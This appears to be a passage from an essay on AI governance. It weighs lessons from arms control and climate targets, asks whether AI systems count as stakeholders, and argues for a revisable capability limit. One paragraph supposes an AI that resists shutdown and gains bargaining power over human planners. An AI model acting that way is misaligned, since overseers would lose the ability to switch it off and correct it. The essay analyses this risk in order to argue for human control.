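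Education also changes people's values, but nobody dismisses a graduate's opinion for that reason. The useful test is whether people's approval depends on the future being good. If they would approve equally of a handover or of human government after living with it, their approval doesn't show which is better. Planners could learn more by asking groups who use AI very differently, including some who refuse it, and by having people write down beforehand what would make them call the plan a failure. Neither method is perfect. For example, people who refuse AI would still live in a society full of it.

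AI systems themselves raise an extreme form of this problem. Nobody knows whether any AI has interests of its own and so counts as a stakeholder. If some do, they could soon outnumber people, and leaving them out would be a much larger omission than leaving flights out of Britain's carbon target. Supporters of "Nature for Nature" already count other species as stakeholders, even though those species can't take part in workshops.

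But a heron's needs don't depend on who plans to drain its marsh, whereas a developer can train an AI to welcome whatever the developer intends, including its own deletion, and then ask for its consent. Giving AI systems votes would be even worse, because if each copy of a model had one, a company could win an election by running more copies. For now, it is sensible to treat AI interests as something a plan might harm, have people from outside the developers speak for those interests, and give AI systems no vote.

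An AI might also matter to a plan because it could disrupt the plan, whether or not it feels anything. At Mont Fleur, leaving out Inkatha was a risk because its members could disrupt the election. An AI that could resist shutdown would have similar bargaining power. Most proposals to slow AI down aim to prevent AI from gaining that power. If a plan relied on negotiating with such a system, people would already have lost much of the control the plan was meant to protect.

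### The case for borrowing, and the case against

People who want to borrow from arms control and climate policy can point out that neither field ever met all six conditions. Inspectors can't find every kilogram of plutonium, and governments chose 2°C without agreeing on what counts as dangerous. Even so, the number of nuclear warheads has fallen from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, and climate policy has helped make the worst emissions scenarios implausible. An imperfect limit gave people something to measure, complain about and improve. A perplexity limit could do the same by giving auditors a reason to enter the companies, where they could then add better measurements.

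Much of the benefit also comes before anyone signs an agreement. AI 2040, for example, had to work out what a secret project could do with hidden chips.

The argument against borrowing from arms control and climate policy is that both improved by failing and trying again. Countries missed the 2,000-warhead target, and warming is about to pass 1.5°C, but people are still there to set new targets. For AI, the last three conditions could fail together. A short deadline is tolerable if people can undo the result, and a permanent step is less frightening if they have decades to prepare. But a step in AI could be both rushed and permanent, and living with it could change what people want. They might then never correct a mistake or even recognise it as one.

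This is a convincing argument against copying the climate approach for a handover or for superintelligence. It is much weaker for the next few years, while people can still switch the systems off and change the rules. During that time, it would be worth trying a limit that companies review every few months, with outside auditors and a published reason for each increase, even if the limit is first set at the wrong level. The argument still rules out a treaty that commits people in 2029 to hand over power in 2040, however carefully the steps are planned.
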